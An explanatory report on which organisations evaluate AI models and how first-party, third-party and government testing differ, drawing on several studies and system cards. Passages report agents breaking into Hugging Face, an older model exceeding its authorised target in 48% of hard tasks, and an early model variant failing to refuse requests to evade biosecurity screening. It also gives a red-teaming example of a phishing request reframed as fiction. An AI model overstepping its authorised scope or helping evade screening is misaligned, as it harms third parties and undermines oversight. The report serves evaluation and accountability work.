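# Who evaluates AI: companies, non-profits, universities and civil-society groups, and how their roles differ

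## What is an AI evaluation, and what kinds of organisation carry one out?

An AI evaluation is a systematic test of what an artificial-intelligence model or system does, can do or causes. An evaluator might measure how well a chatbot solves mathematics problems, whether it answers worse in Kiswahili than in English, or how much electricity its training consumed. Governments and companies now rely on the results. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risk, and several developers (organisations that train AI models, whatever their legal form) have tied their release decisions to internal tests of what a model can do. Most people who choose a model run no tests of their own. They rely on the results in the documents that accompany it, as Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025).

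Several kinds of organisation produce those results. The companies that build models test them, and other firms sell testing as a service. Non-profits, university researchers (many of them PhD students) and civil-society groups, which speak for the public or for affected people, also test models. These evaluators differ in their funding, their access to the models and their reasons for testing, so they are likely to test different things.

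### Evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming and system cards

Researchers define "evaluation" in different ways. Reuel and colleagues use it to mean the systematic assessment of a model's behaviour in context. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, use it for empirical work that establishes a system's safety properties, capabilities and risks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the widest definition: any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. A study of a company's security practices would therefore count. They reserve "verification" for checking one specific claim, such as a stated amount of training compute, and "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance. Much of the older literature uses only the term "audit".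 Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, treat the audit as the formal process and the evaluation as the underlying procedure, such as a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or an uplift study (which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help).

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Every model gets the same tasks, so people can compare the scores. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly.

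In red-teaming, testers attack a system to look for failures that nobody wrote down in advance. A tester might ask a chatbot for a phishing email and, if it refuses, ask again while pretending to be a novelist who needs the email for a scene.

A system card (or model card) is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report tests and known risks. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, published in December 2024, reports the company's own safety tests as well as findings from outside organisations, including the non-profit METR. A system card published by one company can therefore include the work of several evaluators.

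### The jobs within one evaluation

As the o1 card illustrates, an evaluation consists of several jobs: choosing the question, writing the test, running it, interpreting the results, publishing them and paying for the work. One organisation can do them all. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a keynote in which Rumman Chowdhury, head of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice as "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that because the companies building the most advanced models hold the data, the logs and the models themselves, they largely control what is tested, who tests it, where the money comes from, what the public sees and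 how people interpret the results.

Different organisations can also do different parts of the same evaluation. In July 2025 an international network of government AI safety institutes ran a joint exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise. Kenyan researchers created new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. According to Adan and colleagues, who coded the role of every institute in the network's three published exercises, the reports credit the lead with running Kenya's tasks, and the scoring and analysis also used the lead's instruments. Kenyan staff are still co-authors of the report.

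Adan and colleagues describe this as a split between design authority (who decides what to test and how) and infrastructure authority (who controls the compute, data, funding and model access that a test needs). They also give an example of the reverse, in which the EU AI Office ran tests that others had designed. Kenya and Canada are the only two of the ten members with no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises, so national wealth alone does not explain the split. The records do not show whether either country wanted a different role.

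Money complicates the division further. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the Uhura benchmark by translating existing English benchmarks, so people outside the project had done some of the test-writing. It then ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' commercial interfaces, partly with free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI therefore covered some of the cost of a test that included its own models, although Masakhane remained responsible for the design.

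Writing a test and running it are sometimes hard to separate, as Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*. In red-teaming they are almost the same activity, because the tester devises each new attempt after seeing the last answer. For tests written beforehand, the paper lists four arrangements: a government writes the test itself, a government works with a contractor, an outside organisation writes it on a grant, or an AI company writes it.

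Readers of published AI evaluations can seldom tell who did what. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, by developers and outside evaluators, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, 0.75 on who the evaluators were, 0.35 on access and resources, and 0.15 on integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and who paid them. These scores measure only disclosure, so the testing behind a low-scoring report may still have been good.

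### Four kinds of employer

A convenient first sorting of evaluators comes from the interviews that Reuel and colleagues held in September and October 2025, alongside their count of published evaluations of social impacts such as bias and environmental cost. They spoke to ten people and tagged each by employer. Five worked for for-profit companies, two for non-profits and one for a civil-society organisation. The remaining two carried the tag "academia": one worked at a university and the other was a PhD student. (The main text of the paper describes the ten as representatives of for-profit and non-profit model developers, which fits the PhD student and the civil-society interviewee only loosely.)

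The tags are easy to apply and give some indication of where a person's salary comes from, but they are a less clear guide to what the employer does.

Of the two non-profit interviewees, one worked at an organisation that builds large language models and runs evaluations, and the other at one that develops evaluations and works on model governance. EleutherAI is a well-known non-profit that trains its own models, while METR is a non-profit that mainly tests models built by others. When EleutherAI reports on its own models, it has inside knowledge and a reputation to protect, as a company would. METR has no model of its own to defend, but it also has no automatic right to see inside the models it tests.

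The for-profit label covers an even wider range. Some for-profit companies build models, while others are commercial evaluators, which earn money from testing AI systems or from products built on such tests. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement under which Scale AI would test models in cooperation with the US government's AI safety institute, and presented the service to model builders as an efficient way to vet their technology. Companies with the same legal form can also have different roles. Anthropic, which builds the Claude models, and Humane Intelligence, which tests other people's systems, are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters also commit them to a stated public purpose.

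A PhD student may have a supervisor at a university, a stipend from a foundation and a place on a training programme, and each may influence the choice of topic. Senior people can also belong to more than one category. The speakers listed in Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the launch announcement for a network of evaluation organisations, include Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at Berkeley who also runs the non-profit Transluce, and Sarah Schwettmann, who holds research posts at both MIT and Transluce. A third speaker, Conrad Stosz, had been acting director of the US government's testing centre and was at Transluce by January 2026.

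Most civil-society groups are legally non-profits. The American Civil Liberties Union resembles METR more in legal form than in practice. It differs in whom it speaks for, which a label based on legal form would not show.

Reuel and colleagues use a different classification for the organisations that release models: industry, academia, non-profits and community collectives, and government. It adds government and omits civil society. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) sorts by function instead, into model providers, evaluation providers, consumers, regulators, funders and media. This scheme usefully includes people who act on the results, such as investors who steer capital towards high-scoring developers and journalists who report the scores. But it puts academic groups, independent laboratories and outside auditors in one category, so it doesn't help much in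 asking whether a professor and a paid auditor choose different tests. The employer tags are better for that question, provided one also asks how the evaluator is related to the developer.

### First, second and third parties

The standard terms for that relation come from auditing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), a survey of people who audit algorithms, distinguishes three kinds of audit. An internal team conducts a first-party audit, a contractor conducts a second-party audit, and an independent researcher or organisation with no contractual relationship to the target conducts a third-party audit.

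In one first-party evaluation, Amazon internally reviewed a hiring algorithm it was considering and abandoned it after finding that it discriminated against women. The usual example of a third-party evaluation is the news organisation ProPublica's analysis of a commercial tool for predicting whether defendants would reoffend. The analysis found that the tool falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants.

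In the second-party example, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, both university professors, worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. They examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data and published the audit at a peer-reviewed conference. When pymetrics marketed the result as a "third-party audit", many members of the conference's community objected in an open letter, because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. The employer tag for Wilson and Mislove is "academia", which does not show that they were under contract to pymetrics.

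Later writers also used contracts to distinguish types of auditor, but did not always use three categories. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) keeps all three and counts the "big four" consultancies as second parties. *AI auditing* (2024) uses only two, classing auditors as internal if they have any contractual relationship with the target and external otherwise. Under that definition, the "independent auditors" that large platforms must hire under the EU's Digital Services Act are internal.

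Current usage in AI evaluation is much looser. *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes how those firms use "third-party assessments" to confirm their own evaluations or safety claims. Brundage and colleagues also apply the term to assessments that draw on confidential information, and they observe that developers usually grant this access through bespoke contracts whose terms are rarely public. In the vocabulary of 2022, most of this would be called second-party work.

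Reuel and colleagues drop the middle category and ask only whether the results concern the reporter's own model. Of the 248 sources they examined that appeared after a model's release, 20 came from developers that reported on both their own and competitors' models in the same document. The researchers labelled the results for competitors' models third-party.

"Third-party evaluation" is now used in the broad sense, to mean an evaluation by anyone other than the model's developer. A first-party evaluation is one that a developer makes of its own model. Readers can no longer tell from the label "third-party" whether the evaluator has a contract with the developer. Third-party evaluations where the developer has granted access or set terms, paid or unpaid, can be called "evaluations by agreement". They include commissioned tests, a non-profit's unpaid evaluation of an unreleased model, and the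 work of embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access close to that of its staff.

Being a third party is also a weaker condition than being independent. For Adan and colleagues, independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their computing and access. They must also be able to repeat their tests and keep working over time. An organisation with no contract at all may fail these last two requirements. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations, including access, resources and freedom of analysis. Staff of METR, itself an evaluator, contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

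### Government institutes, and the groups side by side

Government institutes also evaluate AI, making them a fifth group alongside the four kinds of employer. NAAIMES (2026), the network that ran the joint exercises described above, has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The British and American institutes test some models before release by agreement with the developers. Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems, which the developers then fixed.

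The table shows each group's usual position, but exceptions are common, especially in the income column. Philanthropy has paid for much independent testing so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls this funding unpredictable and too small to meet demand. "Public access" means access to what any customer or member of the public can use, including open-weight models, which anyone can download.

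| Group | Usual legal form | Usual income | Usual access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that build models | For-profit company, sometimes a public benefit corporation | Sales and investment | Full access to their own models, public access to others |
| Commercial evaluators | For-profit company | Fees and product sales | Whatever the client grants, otherwise public access |
| Non-profit builders | Non-profit or informal collective | Grants and donated computing | Full access to their own models, public access to others |
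| Non-profit evaluators | Non-profit | Mainly philanthropy | Public access, with more by agreement |
| University researchers and PhD students | University | Salaries, stipends, research grants, free credits | Public access |
| Civil-society groups | Non-profit | Donations and foundation grants | Public access |
| Government institutes | State body | Public budget | Public access, with pre-release access by agreement |

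## How is evaluation work divided among these groups?

Developers run most of the tests that appear in their own system cards. Outsiders produce most of the published evaluations of social impact and most of the benchmark scores in one large public database. These findings come from three counts published in 2025 and 2026. They are compatible because the researchers looked in different places. None of the counts measures hours worked or money spent, and all leave out tests with unpublished results.

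### Social impact: release reports and later evaluations

Reuel and colleagues, whose interviews supplied the employer tags used above, made the most detailed of the three counts. They collected the reports that 54 developers published with 186 model releases between 2018 and 2025, treating models from one family that came out together as a single release. They then searched for evaluations published after release and found 248 sources. Of these, 211 contain only third-party results, 17 contain only developers' results for their own models, and 20 contain both. (In their conference abstract, Reuel and colleagues call all 248 "third-party evaluation sources", which is slightly too generous.)

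The researchers looked for seven categories of social impact and scored the detail on each from 0 to 3. A score of 0 means the report does not mention the category. A vague statement that the developer checks for bias scores 1, a concrete result with little explanation of the method scores 2, and a result with enough detail for a reader to interpret it scores 3. They adapted the criteria for environmental and financial costs, because developers usually report these as hardware or resource use.

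In the ten interviews, the researchers showed people charts of the results and asked them to explain the patterns. They recruited interviewees through professional contacts and those people's contacts, so the interviews can suggest reasons for a pattern but can't show how common a view is.

First-party reports scored 0.77 on average, and third-party reports scored 2.64. The averages were 0.72 and 2.62 in an earlier version of the study, which had 183 later sources instead of 248, so the extra sources made little difference.

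The table breaks this down by category. An "item" is one model's score in one category from one source, so a paper that tests twenty models for bias contributes twenty items. The averages in the third column are rough estimates based on the study's published figures and exclude reports that don't address the category.

| Category | Release reports covering it (of 186) | Average score of those reports | Third-party items |
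|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm, such as stereotypes | 61 | 2.1 | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as toxic or culturally offensive text | 93 | 1.8 | 1,388 |
| Performance disparity between groups or languages | 65 | 2.1 | 386 |
| Environmental costs and emissions | 77 | 1.6 | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 | 1.6 | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 | 1.2 | 164 |
| Data and content moderation labour | 15 | 1.5 | 0 |

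A typical release report covers between two and three of the seven categories. Developers and third parties both give the most attention to sensitive content, which makes up about half of all third-party items.

Moderation labour, the work of labelling training data and screening harmful material, gets the least coverage. Only 8.06% of first-party release reports mention it, and the researchers found no third-party item that does. Outsiders can test a chatbot for stereotypes by prompting it repeatedly, without anyone's permission, but they need the developer's records to find out how many people labelled its training data, in which countries and on what tasks. They can sometimes estimate environmental and financial costs from the hardware used, but only if the developer discloses what it was.

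Outside attention is also uneven across models. Reuel and colleagues found the most third-party activity on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3, followed by Alibaba's Qwen models. Their tables list more than 200 third-party items for Google's models and one for those of G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers think popularity explains most of the difference. If so, a small developer's model may get no scrutiny beyond the developer's own release report.

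### Differences between sectors

The researchers also sorted the 186 release reports by the kind of organisation that built the model.

| Builder of the model | Releases | Average, all categories | Environmental costs | Performance disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 8 | 0.77 | 1.50 | 1.62 |
| Industry | 155 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Non-profits | 12 | 0.56 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| Government | 11 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.82 |

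(The 0.77 for academia equals the first-party average above only by coincidence. The first-party average is higher than most of the sector averages because it includes reports that developers published after release. The release reports on their own average about 0.56.)

Academic builders score highest, but their average is based on only eight releases. Two of these came from CompVis, a German research group, and each scored 3 for environmental costs. Without them, the academic average for environmental costs falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The non-profit figure depends heavily on Ai2 and EleutherAI, which account for ten of the twelve non-profit releases.

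Scores for release reports vary far more between companies than between sectors. Google averaged 1.30 over 15 releases and Meta 1.18 over eight, both well above the academic average, while xAI scored 0 in every category for all three of its releases. On environmental costs, Meta averaged 2.75, about twice the non-profit figure.

Reuel and colleagues fitted a regression to test whether any difference between sectors might be more than chance. A regression is a statistical model that, in this case, estimates how strongly each feature of an evaluation is associated with a higher score when the other features stay the same. The features were the developer's sector, whether the AI model's weights were publicly available, the year, and whether the developer or an outsider had reported the result. The regression also gave each developer, country and region its own baseline, which makes it harder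 to mistake one unusually open company for a pattern across its sector.

The results are log-odds, where zero means no difference from industry. On environmental costs, the figure for non-profits is 1.45, so the odds of reaching any given level of the scale are about 4.3 times as high for a non-profit's model as for a company's (e^1.45 ≈ 4.3). If a company's model had a 20% chance of scoring 2 or more, an otherwise similar non-profit's model would have about a 52% chance. For academia, the paper's text gives 1.53, or odds about 4.6 times as high as industry's, but the regression table in the latest version gives 1.35, or about 3.9 times.

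Both estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for non-profits runs from 1.2 to about 16 times the odds for industry, and the interval for academia runs from just under 1.1 to about 15.5 times. These are also the only clear sector differences in the main model, which compares three sectors with industry in seven categories. In the other 19 of those 21 comparisons, the interval includes the possibility of no difference.

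The academic result weakens further when the model uses tighter priors, which build in a stronger assumption that effects are small. The log-odds for academia fall to 0.74, or about twice the odds for industry, and the interval includes the possibility of no difference. The non-profit result holds, at 2.8 times the odds for industry.

These figures are also hard to read as evidence about who reports well, because the researchers fitted the regression to first-party and third-party items together, and "sector" always means the model builder's sector. A detailed university paper on the energy use of an EleutherAI model therefore helps raise the non-profit estimate. Some of the non-profits' advantage may come from outsiders, who can study a model's energy use more easily when its builder publishes the weights and describes the training, as non-profit builders often do. All twelve non-profit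 releases had open weights. The regression adjusts for openness, but not very reliably with so few cases.

The evidence for differences between sectors is weak. Models built by non-profits probably come with more information about their environmental impact than models built by companies. The same is plausible for models built by academics, but less certain. On everything else, the data are consistent with no difference between sectors.

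### How much of the gap between developers and outsiders is real?

The regression shows a much stronger pattern when it compares developers with outsiders. In six of the seven categories, the odds of reaching a given level of detail are between 9 and about 100 times lower for first-party reports than for third-party ones. The seventh category, moderation labour, has no third-party items to compare. The pattern in the other six held when the researchers allowed for some annotators being stricter than others.

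However, the researchers collected and scored the two kinds of document differently. They included every release report and scored it in all seven categories, so a report that never mentions privacy gets 0 for privacy. They found third-party papers by searching for each category separately, with terms such as "stereotype" and "carbon", so a paper about stereotypes was scored for bias but not for privacy. Leaving out a topic therefore lowers a developer's average but not an outsider's.

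Of the 1,302 category scores for release reports (186 reports times seven categories), 873 are zero, and the remaining 429 average about 1.7. Leaving out the zeros, where reports are silent on a category, closes more than half of the gap between release reports and third-party reports, but a difference of about 0.9 points remains.

The gap disappears on financial costs. Third-party evaluations average 1.0 in this category for each of Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, while the 86 release reports that mention the subject average about 1.2. Yet the regression puts the odds for first-party reports nine times lower here too. It can't correct for the zeros given to reports that don't mention costs, because those zeros are part of its data.

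Reports that developers published after release offer a fairer comparison with third-party papers, because the researchers selected both in much the same way, for covering a category. Judging from the published averages, the 191 such items score roughly 2. Reuel and colleagues note that these reports tend to be fuller than those published at release. OpenAI, for example, published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after the model came out. The sample is small, but it suggests that developers score fairly close to outsiders when both report on subjects they have chosen. Such reports are less useful to buyers, who may have had to choose a model long before the reports appeared.

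Reuel and colleagues also give a third-party average for each developer that counts a category with no outside evaluation as zero. By this measure, outside evaluations still score higher than well-known developers' own reports: 1.66 against 0.51 for Anthropic, and 2.11 against 1.30 for Google. For some less prominent developers, the developer's own release report scores higher. G42's report scores 0.86, against 0.43 for outside evaluations, and the report for EuroLLM, a European academic project, scores 0.71 against 0.29. Even with the zeros included, the comparison favours outsiders because it pools the work of many research teams over several years.

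The researchers' choice of papers probably contributes to the remaining gap. They kept only peer-reviewed papers published from 2024 onwards from their search results, although team members could add others and a separate search covered leaderboards (public rankings of models by score). Peer reviewers usually insist on an account of the method, which is what earns a score of 3. Release reports go back to 2018 and include blog posts and press releases, where readers don't expect a full description of an experiment.

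The zeros are still correct, because someone who chooses a model by reading its release report learns nothing about privacy from a report that omits it. But they become misleading when people use the averages to judge who evaluates better. A developer that ran a careful bias test and kept the results to itself would get the same score as one that ran no test. The scale also doesn't measure quality. A flawed benchmark with a full description gets a 3, while a sound internal study with a one-sentence summary gets a 1. When Reuel and colleagues describe third-party coverage as "more rigorous", they claim more than their scores can show.

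Developers often leave social impacts out of their release reports, and when they include them, they usually give less detail than outsiders who specifically study the subject. Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting on bias and environmental impact has declined over time. Their interviewees at for-profit companies attributed the decline largely to commercial and political pressures.

### Why system cards show the opposite pattern

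The second count uses the developers' own documents. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, links every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models (the most advanced ones) to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 came from elsewhere. On average, each card cited nearly five internal evaluations and about two from elsewhere.

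The same few outside evaluators appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Brundage and colleagues also describe a small group of specialised private evaluators that often focus on particular risks. They name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies such as the British and American institutes.

Developers dominate this count and outsiders dominate the other largely because of timing. A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model, and until then only its own staff and the people it has invited can test the model. If a university group downloads the model the following month and finds a serious bias, that finding can't appear in the original card, but the group's paper may well be among the 248 later sources that Reuel and colleagues collected.

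Reuel and colleagues counted only evaluations of social impacts, while the system-card count also covers other subjects. They read some reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's institute but left them out of the statistics because those reports mostly cover other areas, such as biosecurity. Some of the best-known third-party work on frontier models therefore appears only in the system-card count.

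The division also depends on what is counted. Suppose a company publishes a card with five internal tests and two outside ones. Over the next year, three university groups each publish a paper that tests this model and nineteen others for bias. If we count the evaluations in the card, the company ran five of the seven. If we count as Reuel and colleagues do, the universities ran 60, three of them on the company's model. Both counts are correct, but neither measures how much work each group did. One internal test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon might take months of expert time, while adding a twentieth model to an existing bias benchmark might take an afternoon.

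The work looks more evenly divided when measured by the number of documents. Reuel and colleagues count 186 release reports and 231 later sources with at least some third-party results.

The system-card count is more relevant to a decision about whether to release a model, since it shows which evidence the developer chose to make public at the time. It suggests that this evidence comes mainly from the developer, with a small contribution from outsiders to whom the developer gave access. The later literature matters more for what the public eventually learns about a popular model.

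### Who reports benchmark scores?

The third count covers benchmark scores of all kinds. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a database that combines scores from leaderboards, evaluation software and direct contributions. In June 2026 it held 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. (The body of the paper gives a total of 101,955.) This project and the social-impact study both come from the EvalEval Coalition, a research network, and share several lead researchers, so they aren't fully independent sources.

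Third parties report most of these scores. By November 2026 the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the database's public site, listed 134,652 distinct combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 92% from third parties and 8% from developers. The balance is similar for individual prominent models. The June version had 213 results for OpenAI's GPT-5 from 19 organisations, with 27 of them (13%) reported by OpenAI itself.

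These percentages are a poor measure of effort. Once someone has written a benchmark and the software to run it, testing another hundred models mostly takes computing time. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU benchmark, accounts for 5,079 results from just eight organisations. The database is also far from complete. It contains only what its software has collected or its contributors have submitted, and it over-represents English-language benchmarks and frontier-scale models. A large leaderboard adds thousands of third-party scores at once, while a result that a developer mentions in a PDF may never be included. The 92% therefore applies only to this database, not to all testing.

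In the June figures, only the developer had reported a result in 15.1% of cases for benchmarks that test AI agents, 12.5% for general benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low safety share seems at odds with the system cards, where developers report most of the tests. This is probably because the database holds standard benchmarks that anyone can run on a released model. It would miss a developer's private test for dangerous capabilities, which usually produces no score on a public benchmark.

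Two parties rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark. Ghosh and colleagues found 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark in the database, and 98.2% of them had results from only one party. Overlap is more common on popular benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, 41% of the models have results from at least two organisations, but only 3% have results from both the developer and an outsider. Developers and outsiders therefore mostly add different scores to the public record instead of checking each other's.

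Different organisations often report different scores for the same model on the same test. The researchers could compare such scores in 181 cases, and in 94 of them the gap exceeded their 5% threshold. GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranges from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on the source. Differences in set-up, such as the answer length the tester allowed, probably explain many of these gaps. But readers can seldom check, because 96.5% of the results in the June version lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

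For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and a third party had reported a result, which allows another check on the gap in detail with the subject held constant. Third-party reports gave on average only 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and first-party reports gave none, so the standard of reporting is low on both sides. The difference supports the direction of the finding by Reuel and colleagues, without the problem of reports that don't cover a subject. Tools may explain part of it, since some of the software that feeds the database records settings automatically, and a developer's announcement doesn't.

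These data are much less useful for showing how evaluation is divided among outsiders. Reuel and colleagues classify the builders of models by sector but not the third parties who test them. The Evaluation Cards database separates developers from outsiders but does not record whether an outsider is a professor, a company or a charity. The search methods also favour some groups. A filter for peer-reviewed papers suits university researchers, whose careers depend on such papers, but tends to miss a consumer group's report or a commercial evaluator's confidential findings for a client. A low count for civil-society groups in data like these could mean that they test very little, or only that they publish elsewhere.

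## What do the companies that build AI models test, and what do they leave out?

A developer starts testing a model long before releasing it. During training, engineers save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and test whether a change in the training data improved its coding or made its arithmetic worse. The company does not share most of these results with outsiders. Closer to release, it also needs to know whether the model is safe enough to sell and meets the demands of customers and regulators.

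Some tests affect how a company releases a model. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards. To decide where to put such safeguards, Anthropic has to test what the model can do in those fields.

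Companies use other results in advertising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for another model released that month, opens with scores of 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. It also quotes the makers of Devin, a coding agent, who praise the model's results on their internal benchmark, which readers can't check. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces that the models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during pre-release testing.

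A perfect score on ExploitBench attracts customers and is also evidence that the model could help criminals, so the developer has both a commercial and a safety reason to run the test. It has much less commercial reason to run a bias test, because a good score probably wins few customers and a bad one can embarrass the company.

Companies can also claim more in their advertising than their tests show. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. An older model, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The launch post presents this as evidence that Astra is OpenAI's "most aligned model". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes a more limited claim, at least since OpenAI revised it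 six days after publication to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### A system card from November 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the dangerous capabilities of two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the more economical GPT-6.2 Sol, in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to help build better AI). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached "High" for self-improvement.

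In each area, the card separates the evaluations that OpenAI used to assess a rating from "additional informational assessments". Only the first group directly informs the decision about how dangerous the model is. OpenAI decides which group each test belongs in, so it controls how much weight an outsider's test gets, even one it had no part in writing.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of three biology tests. The table sorts the tests by author, tester and purpose. It also includes a test by SecureBio, an outside group that assesses whether AI could help people misuse biology.

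| Test of GPT-6.2 Astra | Who wrote it | Who ran it | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe: predicting whether an experiment will support a hypothesis | OpenAI, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics | OpenAI | Exploring whether a model could help researchers choose what to test |
| EUREKA-Bench: inventing methods for computational biology | OpenAI | OpenAI | Exploring scientific creativity that might lead to dangerous research |
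| Lab automation: carrying out laboratory work in simulation | Sequitur Research | Apparently Sequitur Research | Exploring how much of the work the model can do alone |
| Screening evasion: refusing to help people get past biosecurity screening | SecureBio | SecureBio | Checking the safeguards before launch |

OpenAI calls the first three tests exploratory, so they probably had little or no influence on the ratings. The fourth, the screening-evasion test, led to a change in the model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) explains that the product has two layers of protection. The model can refuse a request, and separate programs called classifiers can block it. When OpenAI switched off the classifiers for the testers, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests in this test. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused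 every request. Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in the model's own refusals and did not give testers a way past the finished product's protections.

Biology is one of the few subjects on which a developer invites outsiders to test a model before release. The headings of the GPT-6 Astra card, published ten weeks earlier, give a better idea of a developer's wider priorities. OpenAI devotes about 50 of the first 70 pages to alignment (whether the model behaves as intended) and monitorability (whether overseers can detect it when it doesn't). These pages include tests by the UK's AI institute and Apollo Research. Hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, take up about one page. The first nine sections have no heading for bias, energy use or the people who labelled the data, though a section on "challenging prompts"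 may well cover hateful content.

A card also protects the company that publishes it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the GPT-6.2 card, skips a good deal of material that he thinks has to be there "in case something goes wrong" but contains no surprises. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, gives customers a different selection. It starts with professional work, computer use and coding, and covers safety just before the prices.

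### The case for self-testing, and the conflict of interest

Outsiders couldn't easily replace the developer's own testers. SecureBio also examined an unreleased variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that had no biological safeguards, and only OpenAI could provide it. METR (2026) judged the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2 partly from its own tests and partly from a questionnaire Anthropic filled in and an interview with one of its researchers. For a broader view, METR refers readers to a later assessment that drew on much more internal information.

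Developers can also start earlier. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, and the model went on sale four days later. OpenAI's staff could test every checkpoint from the beginning, when problems are easier to fix. They also have the money and contacts to build tests such as Bio-Probe, whose answers nobody had published, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them.

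But the same people work for a company that loses sales if the model does badly. Without falsifying anything, they can choose an easier test, keep a poor result in an internal report or avoid asking awkward questions. Reuel and colleagues found that companies' reporting on their own models was weak where bad results could harm their reputation or attract regulators. One interviewee from a for-profit organization told them that developers hesitate to highlight risks.

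OpenAI's "Critical" rating for its own models seems to be limited evidence against this suspicion. A company that wanted to hide bad news would have chosen a lower rating, but skill in cybersecurity also helps sell models. A developer's candour is easier to judge from what it publishes on subjects where a bad result has no commercial benefit.

### How people at these companies explain the choices

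Interviews by Reuel and colleagues give some idea of how companies choose what to test. An interviewee who works on model design at a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another, who works on evaluation, gave as reasons compliance and a wish to "reduce risk surface", so that the company can decide how much risk to tolerate.

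The model designer said that companies consider bias "to a reasonable extent", but that it isn't a priority. "Given the current political climate", the designer added, "it's something we downplay." A developer of evaluations at another for-profit company said of environmental impact that firms don't want to look bad, "so they just don't report anything".

These remarks describe two kinds of omission. If a company runs a bias test and downplays the result, its engineers can still act on it, and only the public doesn't know. If the company never runs the test because it doesn't affect the business, nobody knows the result. Readers can't tell which happened when a release report omits a result or when the company publishes it late. Environmental figures for Google's Gemini 2.0 and Mistral's Mistral Large appeared between about six months and a year and a half after release, but the companies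 may or may not have had them at launch.

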